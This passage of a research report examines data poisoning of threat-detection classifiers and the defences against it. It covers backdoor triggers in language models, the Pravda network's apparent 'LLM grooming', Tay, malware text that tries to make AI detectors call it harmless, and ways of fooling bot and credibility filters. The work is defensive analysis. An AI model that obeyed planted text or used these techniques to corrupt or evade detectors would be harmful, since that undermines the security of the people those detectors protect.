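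Fine-tuning may give an attacker a more direct way to influence a threat classifier. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Judging whether a text is positive or negative is fairly similar to judging whether a post is relevant, so a similar attack might make a classifier dismiss posts that contain a chosen phrase. But the attacker would have to get the examples, with the desired labels, into a much smaller dataset.

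The trigger would also have to appear in whatever the system examines later, which is feasible if the attacker writes the phishing message or controls the network traffic. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical intrusion detector that has such a trigger. It also reports that nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, so an organisation that found one might have to retrain its model from clean data.

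## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers attacked their own copies of a system. Outside the laboratory, spammers have tried to skew at least one live filter, and doctored files have made commercial antivirus products block harmless software. But as of October 2026, no one seems to have published proof that an attacker has poisoned a threat detector trained on open sources.

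Proving a case of data poisoning outside the laboratory would require showing that false material reached the training data, that someone put it there on purpose, and that it changed the model's later decisions. Most reported cases establish only one or two of these points.

### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

The clearest account of deliberate attempts comes from Google. Elie Bursztein, who worked on the company's defences against abuse, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's machine-learning filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

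This is label flipping, and Gmail users can do it with the button for reporting whether a message is spam. The reports are used as labels, so spammers don't have to fool an analyst. Suppose 1,000 genuine users report a message as spam and the filter weights every report equally. If the spammers control 9,000 accounts that received the message and report it as legitimate, 90% of the labels will be wrong.

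The evidence of intent is good, because Google could see the reports and honest users have little reason to mark spam as legitimate in huge coordinated waves. The effect is unknown, because Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports there were or whether any of the four attempts changed what the filter let through. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that scores senders' reputations, so an attacker who skewed one part might still have failed to deliver any spam.

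Bursztein describes a second kind of attack, which aims to make a system treat legitimate content as abusive. In 2017, for example, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. He doesn't report that a model learned anything from those ratings.

Gmail's filter learns from its users' private mail, so neither case involves open-source intelligence, but both show that people will attack the feedback a system learns from if they expect to gain by doing so.

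### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a Google service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines and shares the results with security companies. Anyone can upload files to it, as they can to the platforms in the attack that Severi and colleagues designed.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, a group of related programs that lock files and demand payment. Someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, code that was 74% to 98% similar, and the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a finished file. The researchers concluded that someone had used a program to produce many variants of one original. Some of the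 variants wouldn't run, but antivirus engines still assigned them to the ransomware family.

An earlier wording of the case, preserved in a copy of the project's files under the title *added VirusTotal case-study*, makes stronger claims. According to it, several vendors began to classify the samples as ransomware even though most of the samples didn't work, and these samples poisoned the data used to train models for this ransomware family.

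The second claim is plausible, but no measurements support it. Neither version identifies an affected model or compares a detector's accuracy before and after the uploads. The actor is unknown, and MITRE lists no references for the case. Whoever made the variants may have wanted to corrupt training data, but could also have been testing which variants the engines would miss, or have been a student trying out a mutation program.

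Even if a detector did learn from the files, the likely damage is unclear. The broken variants came from real ransomware, so the label "ransomware" was not entirely wrong. A model trained on them might get better at recognising altered copies, flag harmless files that share some of the code, or give too much weight to one ransomware family.

The catalogue contains few cases of this kind. Of its first 17 entries, 12 are exercises in which researchers tested a system or reproduced a model. Only two of the five real incidents, the VirusTotal case and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, involve people giving harmful examples to a learning system. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations and launched it on Twitter in March 2016. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, and it began to write similar ones to other people. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

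Tay is the clearest case here of hostile accounts changing the behaviour of a system connected to a public platform. But Tay was meant to imitate the people who talked to it, while a threat classifier normally learns from labelled examples. MITRE's description gives no figure for how much of Tay's abusive output came from learning.

In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported a malware prototype on VirusTotal that contained text addressed to language models, apparently designed to make an AI-based detector report that the file was harmless. The text didn't work on the models Check Point tested. Even if it had, this would have been evasion rather than data poisoning, because the text targeted the detector's input, not its training data. The prototype suggests that malware authors have begun to write for AI-based detectors.

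### Harmless files that antivirus companies flagged

In August 2015 Reuters published allegations that Kaspersky Lab, a large Russian antivirus company, had deliberately caused its rivals' products to flag harmless files. The report, reprinted by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, covers a public experiment, a disputed accusation and several attacks by unknown people.

The experiment is the best documented of these. Kaspersky suspected that competitors were copying its verdicts, so it had ten harmless files listed on VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other security companies had declared all ten dangerous. A Kaspersky analyst presented the results in Moscow in January 2010. Sources differ on who made the files, though this doesn't affect the result. Reuters says Kaspersky did, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, credits a German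 computer magazine.

Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test. His company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway. A week later about half of the products did, although Dr.Web never had. In this case, the first products made genuine mistakes without anyone supplying a false verdict, and others seem to have copied them.

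These tests matter for machine learning because Severi and colleagues assumed that an attacker can't control the antivirus engines that label the training files. This is normally true, but the engines' votes only appear independent. If a developer labels a file "malicious" once ten engines flag it, a single false verdict that spreads to 14 others is enough to produce a wrong label.

Neither test measured a trained model, and the companies may simply have copied entries into lists of known bad files. One reader of the KrebsOnSecurity article defended sharing verdicts in this way as a sensible division of labour, since each company can then examine files that its competitors haven't.

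The accusation is much less certain. Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had run a secret campaign against Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013. They said the company's engineers added malicious code to common, legitimate files and uploaded the results anonymously, so that competitors' products would also flag the clean originals. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

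Kaspersky denied the accusations, calling them "meritless and simply false" in a statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015). Sharov, a competitor with no obvious reason to protect Kaspersky, said it wasn't clear to him that the company had deliberately attacked others.

Someone did distribute doctored files, however, and four companies described the consequences.

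| Company | What it reported | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Its products wrongly flagged files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam | November 2012 |
| Microsoft | Its antivirus quarantined harmless printer software | March 2013 |
| AVG | Waves of bad samples, usually four times a year | About four years, until early 2013 |
| Avast | A large range of doctored network drivers in different language versions | No date given |

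The Microsoft case is the most detailed. Many customers complained that the company's antivirus had blocked a piece of printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's research on malware, found the cause in about six hours. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file. Microsoft's system had classified the altered copy as malicious, and then the original too, because the two looked similar. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of other legitimate files that someone had altered in this way.

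Of the documented cases, this comes closest to a confirmed poisoning of commercial threat detection. The attacker clearly doctored the files on purpose, and they led to wrong decisions about files the attacker had never touched. But the report doesn't state whether Microsoft's product had retrained a statistical model on the altered file or had applied a fixed similarity rule, and it gives no figure for any change in the overall false positive rate.

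No one identified the attacker. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer software. Ondrej Vlcek, then Avast's chief operating officer, suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense.

The problem seems to have shrunk after 2013. AVG's former technology chief said the bad samples stopped after the company improved its detection engine and set up special filters, and other companies became less willing to accept a competitor's verdict unchecked.

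### Popularity rankings as a source of harmless examples

Doctored files can make a detector raise false alarms. The malicious-domain detectors described at the start of the report commonly take their harmless examples from lists of popular websites, so a manipulated list could instead make them miss malicious domains.

*Tranco* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2018) examined how security researchers use these rankings and how easily an outsider could change them. It found 133 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2015 and 2018 that used the ranking by Alexa, an Amazon subsidiary. Nineteen of these treated the ranking as a source of harmless websites, for example to train or test a classifier.

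Alexa estimated popularity partly from page visits reported by a browser extension. The researchers submitted false visits to their own test domains and checked where the domains appeared in the ranking. They also tested Alexa's paid service, which counted visits directly on a customer's website, and a ranking by the technology company Cisco, which was based on domain name lookups.

| Ranking and data source | False traffic | Rank reached |
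|---|---|---|
| Alexa, browser extension | 1 page visit | Within the top million |
| Alexa, browser extension | 12 page visits | 370,461 |
| Alexa, paid service | Up to 16,000 requests a day | 28,798 |
| Cisco Umbrella | Look-ups from about 1,000 internet addresses | About 200,000 |

The paid service cost $19.99 a month for one website. It placed the test domain in the top 100,000 on 48 of 52 days, and Alexa reported the visits as "100.0% real traffic" in its own statistics. The extension was free, but only about a fifth of the test profiles produced a ranking. At that rate, an attacker would have had to try about 50,000 domains to get 10,000 into the list of one million. Those 10,000 domains would make up 1% of the list, the same share that Severi and colleagues poisoned in their main experiments on malware detectors.

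Such an attacker might not have needed to register the domains. Both Alexa and Cisco sometimes ranked domain names that didn't exist, and Alexa's servers never visited the test sites to check them.

Using only the highest-ranked sites would have made manipulation harder, but perhaps not by much. A presentation by Le Pochat and colleagues quotes a study that took its harmless pages from Alexa's top 20,000 sites. The test domains never ranked that high, but the researchers estimated from Alexa's traffic data that about 1,000 page views would be enough to reach rank 10,000.

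Timing was a bigger obstacle. A domain promoted through the extension appeared on the list a day after the false visits and disappeared the next day, because Alexa by then averaged traffic over a single day. An attacker would have had to either know when the developer would download the list or keep up the false visits until then. Carlini and colleagues described a similar condition for attacks on copies of Wikipedia.

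Even without such an attack, the rankings contained sites flagged as dangerous. On 31 May 2018, Le Pochat and colleagues compared four of them with Google's list of dangerous sites. Majestic, a ranking based on links between websites, contained 2,162 flagged domains, or 0.22% of its entries. Cisco's had 1,011, Alexa's had 547, and Quantcast, a shorter list, had 224. Some security products nevertheless let through every domain on a ranking. Quad9, which blocks access to malicious domains, exempted all those listed by Majestic. A criminal who got a domain onto that list could therefore get it past Quad9 immediately, even if no model was trained on the list.

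The researchers showed that outsiders could manipulate the rankings, but they didn't train a detector on a manipulated list. The damage would depend on what the false entries had in common. A few thousand unrelated names among a million would probably have very little effect on a detector. But names produced by one algorithm share patterns of letters, so the detector might learn to treat that algorithm's other domains as harmless too.

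Amazon has since closed Alexa, but newer rankings face the same problem. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in November that domains used to control the Aisuru botnet had repeatedly overtaken Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft in a public ranking by the internet company Cloudflare. Aisuru's botnet, a network of hacked devices under one operator's control, had hundreds of thousands of devices, including many poorly secured home routers. At one point its domains held first and third place in the ranking.

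Cloudflare's chief executive said the operators were deliberately boosting their domains' rank while also attacking the company's domain-name service. He was well placed to observe the traffic, but intent is harder to establish here than in the Gmail case because hacked devices have to contact their controllers, so a very large botnet could climb such a ranking as a side effect. Cloudflare responded by hiding the names in the published list. No one has reported an effect on a trained model. First place is also a poor choice for anyone hoping to corrupt training data unnoticed, since a domain at rank 60,000 might have attracted no attention.

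### Fake researchers, invented breaches and false ship positions

Another group of cases involves false material in the sources that intelligence analysts use. The evidence of deception is often stronger in these cases, but the targets were people, and nobody has shown that the false material changed a trained model.

In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group reported that a North Korean government-backed group had spent months posing as security researchers. The group ran a research blog and several Twitter accounts, which promoted one another's posts. It published analyses of publicly known vulnerabilities and a video of a supposedly working exploit. When viewers pointed out that the video was fake, another of the group's accounts insisted that it was genuine. The accounts then invited real researchers to collaborate and sent them files containing malware.

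VulnCheck, a company that collects information on vulnerabilities, described a similar operation in June 2023. The people behind it invented a security firm and created GitHub and Twitter accounts for its supposed staff, using photographs of real researchers. They advertised exploits for unknown flaws in products such as Signal and Chrome. Anyone who ran the code installed malware instead.

In both cases the malware leaves little doubt that the operators wanted access to researchers' computers, and there is no sign that they thought about classifiers. But a monitor such as SYNAPSE follows accounts that look like these, and a claim about a Chrome exploit would pass a filter for product names. The North Korean group had also posted accurate material, which makes an account look reliable to a system that rates sources by their past accuracy. If a monitor had collected the posts and an analyst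 had accepted them, the posts could have become training examples even though the attack was aimed at people.

False reports of data breaches need even less planning. In February 2024 a group called Mogilevich claimed to have stolen 189 gigabytes of data from Epic Games. Epic said it had found no evidence of this, and within days the group admitted that it had invented the theft to cheat other criminals. In June 2025, news media around the world reported a leak of 16 billion passwords as a new breach, but the technology site BleepingComputer pointed out that it was a collection of previously stolen data. The password story spread largely through misunderstanding rather than fraud, but a classifier trained on the headlines would receive much the same kind of false example from either case.

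Ship tracking has a comparable weakness. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and public websites display this data. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the monitoring organisation Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for nearly 100 warships, some of them in sensitive waters. Satellite images showed no ship at some of the reported positions. The tracks looked realistic and followed common patterns, which suggests that someone made them deliberately, but Bergman couldn't establish who. A model trained to recognise normal naval movements could learn from such tracks, though nobody has reported a case of this.

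*Evidence Poisoning*, a 2026 essay by Dekens for OSINT practitioners, describes how one false claim can seem to have many sources. An anonymous account posts a screenshot, others repost it, a low-quality website writes an article about it, and an AI tool summarises all of them as "several online sources". An analyst who counts appearances rather than origins will overestimate the evidence. Dekens uses invented examples to warn of a plausible process and does not report new incidents.

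### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence language models through public text. Its sites, about 150 in all, republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers and are awkward to use, so the group suggested that the articles were meant for search engines and the programs that collect training data, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

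There is some more direct evidence of intent. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, cites a January 2025 speech in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American who produces pro-Russian disinformation. He said that spreading Russian narratives could change AI systems worldwide. The remark shows that people in this field have the idea, but it doesn't prove that the operators built the network for that purpose, since mass republication is also an easy way to rise in ordinary search results.

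Researchers disagree on how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, and seven chatbots cited articles from the network.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and got a very different result. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's websites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. These references appeared mainly in answers to questions that had little reliable coverage.

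The two rates aren't directly comparable because the audits used different questions and only some of the same chatbots. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed that the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write a text based on it. Such questions show what a chatbot can be led to repeat, but ordinary users probably ask them less often. Still, a low average rate can hide a serious weakness on obscure subjects. The AI agents that Park and colleagues tested had the same weakness with recent vulnerabilities.

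More importantly, neither rate measures data poisoning in the strict sense, because a chatbot that cites an article from the network may have found it through a web search rather than in its training data. A researcher could separate the two effects by switching off web search and comparing models trained with and without the network's articles. Only developers can easily do this at full scale, and none seems to have published the result.

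The network's 3.6 million articles a year are less alarming than a comparison with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor suggests. The articles are about the war in Ukraine, elections and other subjects that many other people also write about, so they lack the advantage of a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else.

### Why is there no confirmed case?

Perhaps few attackers have tried to poison detectors trained on open sources. Spammers targeting Gmail knew that the filter existed and that user reports influenced it, and every message that got through was worth money to them. Attackers may not know that a company's threat monitor exists, what it collects or when it will next be retrained. For most criminals, it is simpler to change the malware or phishing message until it gets past the detector, because they can see the benefit immediately.

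Secrecy is another possible explanation. Companies have little reason to announce that someone has corrupted their products. Batchelder told Reuters about the printer software two years after the event, and Google disclosed the attempts on Gmail without saying how they ended. An intelligence agency would presumably publish even less.

Other attacks go unrecognised. The reported cases were conspicuous. McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one ransomware family, Microsoft's customers complained about their printers, and Aisuru's domains appeared above Google's. A careful attacker would avoid such signs. Severi and colleagues' backdoors, for example, hardly affected accuracy on clean files. Even a visible error can look like an ordinary one. Security executives told Reuters that false positives have many causes and that companies often correct them after a few customers are affected, so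 the damage from deliberate attacks is hard to estimate.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. Suppose that *n* attacks have succeeded, that victims notice each one with probability *d*, and that they publish what they noticed with probability *r*. If the attacks are independent, the chance that none becomes public is

$$(1 - dr)^n$$

If victims notice one attack in ten and publish one in five of those, *dr* is 0.02. There would then be a 67% chance that none of 20 successful attacks had become public, but only a 2% chance that none of 200 had. If victims noticed half of the attacks and published half of those, *dr* would be 0.25, and at least one of 20 attacks would almost certainly have become public.

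These probabilities are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, which differ between types of attack. Flooding a detector with false alarms annoys its users, so *d* should be fairly high for that attack. The absence of public cases is therefore reasonable evidence that crude attacks with large effects are rare. It is much weaker evidence that targeted attacks and backdoors are rare, because their *d* may be close to zero.

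To confirm a suspected case, an organisation would need records of the exact data used for each version of the model and the account or upload that supplied each example. Many organisations may not have these records. Those that do could retrain the model without the suspicious examples and see whether the errors disappeared. In 2013 Batchelder told his staff not to look for the person who had doctored the files, because he considered it more urgent to fix a system that relied on trust.

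## How well can false sources and accounts be screened out?

Antivirus companies seem to have had less trouble with doctored files once they became less willing to accept competitors' verdicts unchecked. Developers who train models on social media posts can be more selective too, by collecting only from trusted accounts, scoring each post's credibility, removing accounts that look fake, or waiting until independent sources agree. All of these methods also discard or delay some genuine reports, which may include the first warning of an attack.

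### Lists of trusted accounts

Sabottke and colleagues tested their exploit predictor with a list of trusted users. For each user, they calculated what share of the user's tweets concerned exploited vulnerabilities and what share of all exploited vulnerabilities the user had mentioned. They then ranked users by the harmonic mean of the two. The table shows this score for three imaginary users who tweet once about each vulnerability they mention. Of the 5,865 vulnerabilities, 77 were exploited.

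| Vulnerabilities the user tweets about | Share of tweets on exploited flaws | Share of exploited flaws covered | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,865 | 1.3% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Heartbleed only | 100% | 1.3% | 0.03 |
| 20, of which 10 were exploited | 50% | 13% | 0.21 |

The ranking therefore puts selective users above news bots that repeat everything and the thousands of people who tweet only about famous flaws. The top users included security researchers and computer repairers who post about the viruses they find in their shops. The trusted list was the top 20%, or about 6,400 users.

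Restricting the predictor to these users left its precision about the same. Sabottke and colleagues conclude that the list protects against "low tier" attackers, but they give no results for a simulated attack on the restricted predictor. The comparison may also favour the list if they ranked users on all the vulnerabilities, including those in the test data, because the ranking would then have used the outcomes the predictor was tested on.

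A patient attacker could probably get onto such a list, because the ranking doesn't reward users for reporting flaws early. A fake account that repeated news about ten flaws Symantec had already named would score 0.23, slightly more than the selective user in the table.

Gaps in the labels also carry over into the list. In June 2014, developers disclosed the "Futex" bug, which let attackers take full control of Linux systems. Attackers soon exploited it, but the study counted it as unexploited because Symantec's signatures didn't cover Linux. A user who accurately warned about it would have moved down the ranking.

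Futex also shows why trusted lists are attractive. Sabottke and colleagues found that 20 influential tweets shaped most of the discussion, from the disclosure to the exploit's appearance in a public archive. Following a few well-chosen accounts can therefore capture most of the useful information, but the researchers warn that it also makes the system more vulnerable if someone hijacks one of them.

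A list of trusted sources would let through false posts from a trusted account that has been hacked, and might give them extra weight. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency that would be on almost any such list, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) cites reports that the Dow Jones share index fell by 145 points within two minutes and that the wider market briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

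### Scoring the credibility of a post

Khurana and colleagues developed a filter that scores each post before a threat-intelligence system uses it. They collected 14,500 posts from Reddit forums on cybersecurity and related subjects. Five graduate students specialising in cybersecurity labelled 2,000 of these, chosen at random, with three students judging whether each post was credible. The students could consult vulnerability records and established news sites.

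The researchers kept only the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough, of which 953 were credible and 253 were not. The 794 posts they dropped were probably the hardest to judge, so the test was easier for the filter than a live forum would be.

One part of the filter looks at the post's vocabulary. It picks out security terms, such as product names and types of attack, and represents each term by a list of numbers, so that terms with similar uses have similar numbers. Adding up the lists gives the post a position in space. The researchers calculated the centre of the credible posts and the centre of the non-credible ones, and defined a reputation score as

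$$s = 1 - \frac{d_c}{d_c + d_i}$$

Here *d*ᶜ and *d*ⁱ are the post's distances from the credible and non-credible centres. A post scores 1 at the credible centre, 0 at the non-credible centre, and 0.5 halfway between them. One post reported that an exploit worked against websites with a certain Joomla add-on. Its *d*ᶜ was 0.00697 and its *d*ⁱ was 0.02646, so it scored 1 − 0.00697/0.03343, or 0.79. A post mocking the developers of a cryptocurrency after a botched repair scored 0.10.

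The score measures how closely a post resembles others that the students found credible, so it is weak evidence of whether the claim is true. A false report with the same security terms as a true one gets the same score. A report of an entirely new type of attack might be far from both centres. Its score would then be close to 0.5, because the two distances can't differ by more than the distance between the centres.

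The other part of the filter uses details about the post and its author. The most useful were the post's length and age, the reputation of any website it linked to, and the author's "karma", the points Reddit users earn for their posts and comments. Older posts tended to be more credible, which is a drawback for a system meant to give early warnings.

The test set had about equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts, so guessing would be right about half the time. A filter using only the author and post details was 58.0% accurate, one using only the vocabulary was 66.9% accurate, and one using both was 71.5% accurate. The combined filter passed 69% of the credible posts but also 26% of the non-credible ones. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 posts, 50 of them false.

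| | Passed | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 659 | 291 | 950 |
| False posts | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| Total | 672 | 328 | 1,000 |

The filter reduces the share of false posts from 5% to 2%, but it discards nearly eight true posts for each false one it catches. These figures assume that "credible" is the positive class in the published rates, which Khurana and colleagues don't specify. If "credible" is the negative class, the filter lets through about 15 false posts and discards 250 true ones.

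A determined attacker would probably do better than these figures suggest, because the non-credible posts in the test were ordinary weak posts that nobody had written to get past a filter. An attacker who bought an old account with plenty of karma would already have two of the signs the filter uses to identify reliable authors, and could also choose the post's vocabulary and links.

### Can detectors recognise fake accounts?

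Another approach is to judge the account and remove all its posts if it looks fake. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two bot detectors on 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, 43% of which were bots. One detector used 24 details of an account's history and profile, such as its age, follower count and the digits in its name. The other used 12 simple features of the account's text, such as the number of links and hashtags.

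Katyal measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector using account history scored 0.977, one using text scored 0.830, and one combining the two scored 0.981, so the text added very little.

Katyal then edited the bots' tweets to make their links, hashtags and capital letters more like those of human users. On a separate set of accounts, this lowered the text detector's score from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal replaced the bots' text features with values from human accounts, the score fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history detector was unaffected because it doesn't use the text. The test didn't use a language model, but one could presumably make such changes and many others.

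At its standard setting, the history detector missed 12% of the bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the people. If an attacker added 15,000 fake accounts to the roughly 32,000 genuine users in the study by Sabottke and colleagues, the detector would miss about 1,770 of the fake accounts and remove about 1,100 genuine users. At 20 tweets each, the missed accounts could post 35,000 tweets, more than three times the number of random tweets that badly damaged Suciu's predictor.

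Even these rates may be too favourable. In Katyal's data, 46% of the people had Twitter's verification mark, compared with 1% of the bots, so many of the people were unusually prominent. X now sells the mark, and dealers sell old accounts. Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes in behaviour, such as an account that posts about a hobby for six years and then posts coordinated political messages for six weeks, but didn't test this.

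Network-based detectors look at the connections between accounts. SybilRank, a method from 2012, relies on the idea that one actor can connect fake accounts to each other at will but will find it harder to get genuine users to connect with them. The operator gives some accounts known to be genuine a supply of "trust". At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its connections:

$$T_{k+1}(v) = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{T_k(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

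*Tₖ* is the trust an account holds after *k* steps, *N*(*v*) is the set of accounts connected to *v*, and deg(*u*) is the number of connections *u* has. SybilRank stops after a few steps, before trust has spread evenly through the whole network. It then divides each account's trust by its number of connections and ranks the accounts by the result, with the likely fakes at the bottom.

Suppose that 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake accounts have 20 connections each, and only 100 connections join the two groups. If trust starts evenly spread among the genuine accounts, 0.5% of it crosses to the fake ones in the first step. After ten steps, the average genuine account still has about 20 times as much trust as the average fake one. If 1,000 connections join the groups, it has only about twice as much.

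This makes purchased followers less useful to an attacker, because fake followers add little trust. A hijacked account, however, keeps the connections its owner made and would still rank as genuine. SybilRank also works best with mutual friendships, where both sides have to agree. Following someone on X normally requires no consent, so a connection there is weaker evidence that an account is genuine.

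Newer detectors use neural networks to learn from connections, profiles and posts together. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports that adding language models to detectors raised F1 by up to nine percentage points on *TwiBot-22*, a standard test collection of almost a million labelled accounts.

### Accounts run by language models

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for accounts that use language models to write their posts. The detector analyses an account's profile and estimates how likely its tweets are to be machine-written. It also records the account's activity as a string of letters, with one letter each for original posts, reposts and replies, and measures how far the string can be compressed. A bot that repeats the same routine produces a string that compresses well.

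The researchers used one collection of real accounts from 2023 and one of simulated accounts from 2024. The table compares their detector's accuracy with that of four others. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Detector | Main evidence | Real accounts | Simulated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | Profile, activity and text | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| TRACE-Bot, profile only | Profile | 98.5% | 99.0% |
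| CACL | Connections | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| SEBot | Connections | 93.4% | 60.0% |
| BotMoE | Profile, text and connections | 93.2% | 66.3% |
| LMBot | Text and connections | 89.7% | 48.5% |

On the real accounts, TRACE-Bot's published rates correspond to missing three of 228 bots and wrongly flagging four of 228 people. Some detectors that did well on these accounts were little better than guessing on the simulated ones. CACL, a network-based detector, did well on both, so the failures don't show that this approach has stopped working.

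The profile alone was enough for detection. Without it, TRACE-Bot's accuracy fell to 92.8% on the real accounts and 78.3% on the simulated ones. This agrees with Katyal's finding that text adds little, even though Wang and colleagues designed their detector to combine text and behaviour.

The profile may not work as well against a new network of fake accounts. Wang and colleagues divided each collection at random, so they tested the detector on bots from the same source as those it was trained on. It may have learned the habits of one operator, or the way a simulation fills in profiles. Researchers can also label only the real bots they recognise, so the best-disguised accounts are probably missing from the data.

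A defender could combine an account detector with a credibility filter. If their errors were independent, the two together would let through only about 3% of false posts and keep 67% of true ones, based on the rates from Katyal and from Khurana and colleagues. But both methods use account age and signs of past activity. An attacker who bought well-used old accounts would be more likely to get past both, so the real share of false posts that pass could be much higher.

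### Attacks on the detectors themselves

Most fake-account detectors are classifiers too, so an attacker might poison their training data instead of the threat-detection system's. A damaged detector could let through fake accounts or remove the security researchers whose warnings matter most.

Kantartopoulos, Pitropakis and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Fake Twitter Account Detection*, tested two poisoning attacks on a detector trained on account details from about three million tweets about the 2016 US election. In one attack, they relabelled fake accounts as genuine. In the other, they copied existing entries, altered details such as the author and region, and added the copies with a "genuine" label. They ran both attacks on the whole dataset and on 12 chunks of data, to imitate a detector being retrained on new data.

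The data repair method compared each entry with its five nearest neighbours. It flagged an entry as suspicious if more than 60% of those neighbours had a different label, and used these flags to decide how many labels to change.

| Attack | Share poisoned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, whole collection | 7% | 81% | 48% | 81% |
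| Added entries, whole collection | 5% | 81% | 38% | 88% |
| Changed labels, average of 12 chunks | 5% | 83% | 44% | 71% |
| Added entries, average of 12 chunks | 10% | 83% | 67% | 77% |

A small share of false labels did a surprising amount of damage, possibly in part because the detector learns with AdaBoost. This method combines many simple decision rules and gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. A falsely labelled account looks like such an error, so AdaBoost may concentrate on the entries the attacker has altered.

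But the detector was erratic even without an attack. Its accuracy on clean data ranged from 37% in one chunk to 98% in others, and in the worst chunk the added entries raised it to 83%. The repair also made the poisoned detector worse in four of the 12 chunks. The averages therefore reflect this particular detector more than detectors in general.

In *Analysis of the Impact of Poisoned Data within Twitter Classification Models*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, Price (2019) found a more gradual effect. Price trained nine models, using three learning methods on each of three kinds of bot: accounts that imitate people, accounts that send spam, and fake followers. The models were between 93% and 98% accurate before Price poisoned the training data by adding wrongly labelled copies of randomly chosen accounts. With copies equal to as much as 20% of the data, accuracy fell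 by up to 20 percentage points. The method that labels an account according to its nearest neighbours held up best.

Price also tested an attack that kept the labels correct. In all three groups, bots tended to have liked very few tweets. To stop the models relying on this sign, Price added copies of bots with up to 2,500 more likes. Eight of the nine models showed no significant loss of accuracy. The ninth model's accuracy fell to around 80%, and a filter that removed unusual entries from the training data restored most of the loss.

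The two studies suggest that protecting the labels matters more than hiding the features. Both assume that the attacker can get false labels into the training set, which someone who only opens fake accounts normally can't do. Price notes that researchers often pay large numbers of anonymous online workers to label accounts, and that an attacker could pose as some of them. If a detector learned from user reports, an attacker could also submit false ones, as spammers tried to do with Gmail.

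### Why ten accounts may be one source

When many people report the same thing, the report usually becomes more believable. How much more depends on whether they decided to post independently. Suppose an analyst gives a new claim a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19, and each user is twice as likely to post the claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten users post it independently, the odds double ten times:

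$$\frac{1}{19} \times 2^{10} \approx 54$$

If a claim starts with a 5% probability of being true and each independent post doubles the odds, ten such posts raise the odds to about 54 to 1, a probability of 98%. If one person controls all ten accounts, there was only one decision to post, so the odds double only once and the probability is still below 10%. If that person would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, the posts are no evidence and the probability remains 5%.

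Analysts usually can't tell which of these cases they are looking at. If ten matching posts appear for half of all true claims, and organised campaigns also produce ten for one false claim in 100, the posts multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 50, which brings the probability to about 72%. A hundred matching posts would be no more convincing if a campaign could produce them just as often, so cheap fake accounts limit how much an analyst can learn from the number of posts alone.

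To count sources properly, an analyst needs a record of each report's origin, or provenance. Mitra and colleagues (2021) proposed storing this record with each fact in a knowledge graph. With such a graph, an analyst who saw the two false methods attributed to the SolarWinds hack could find that both came from the same report. If that source proved unreliable, the analyst could remove everything taken from it.

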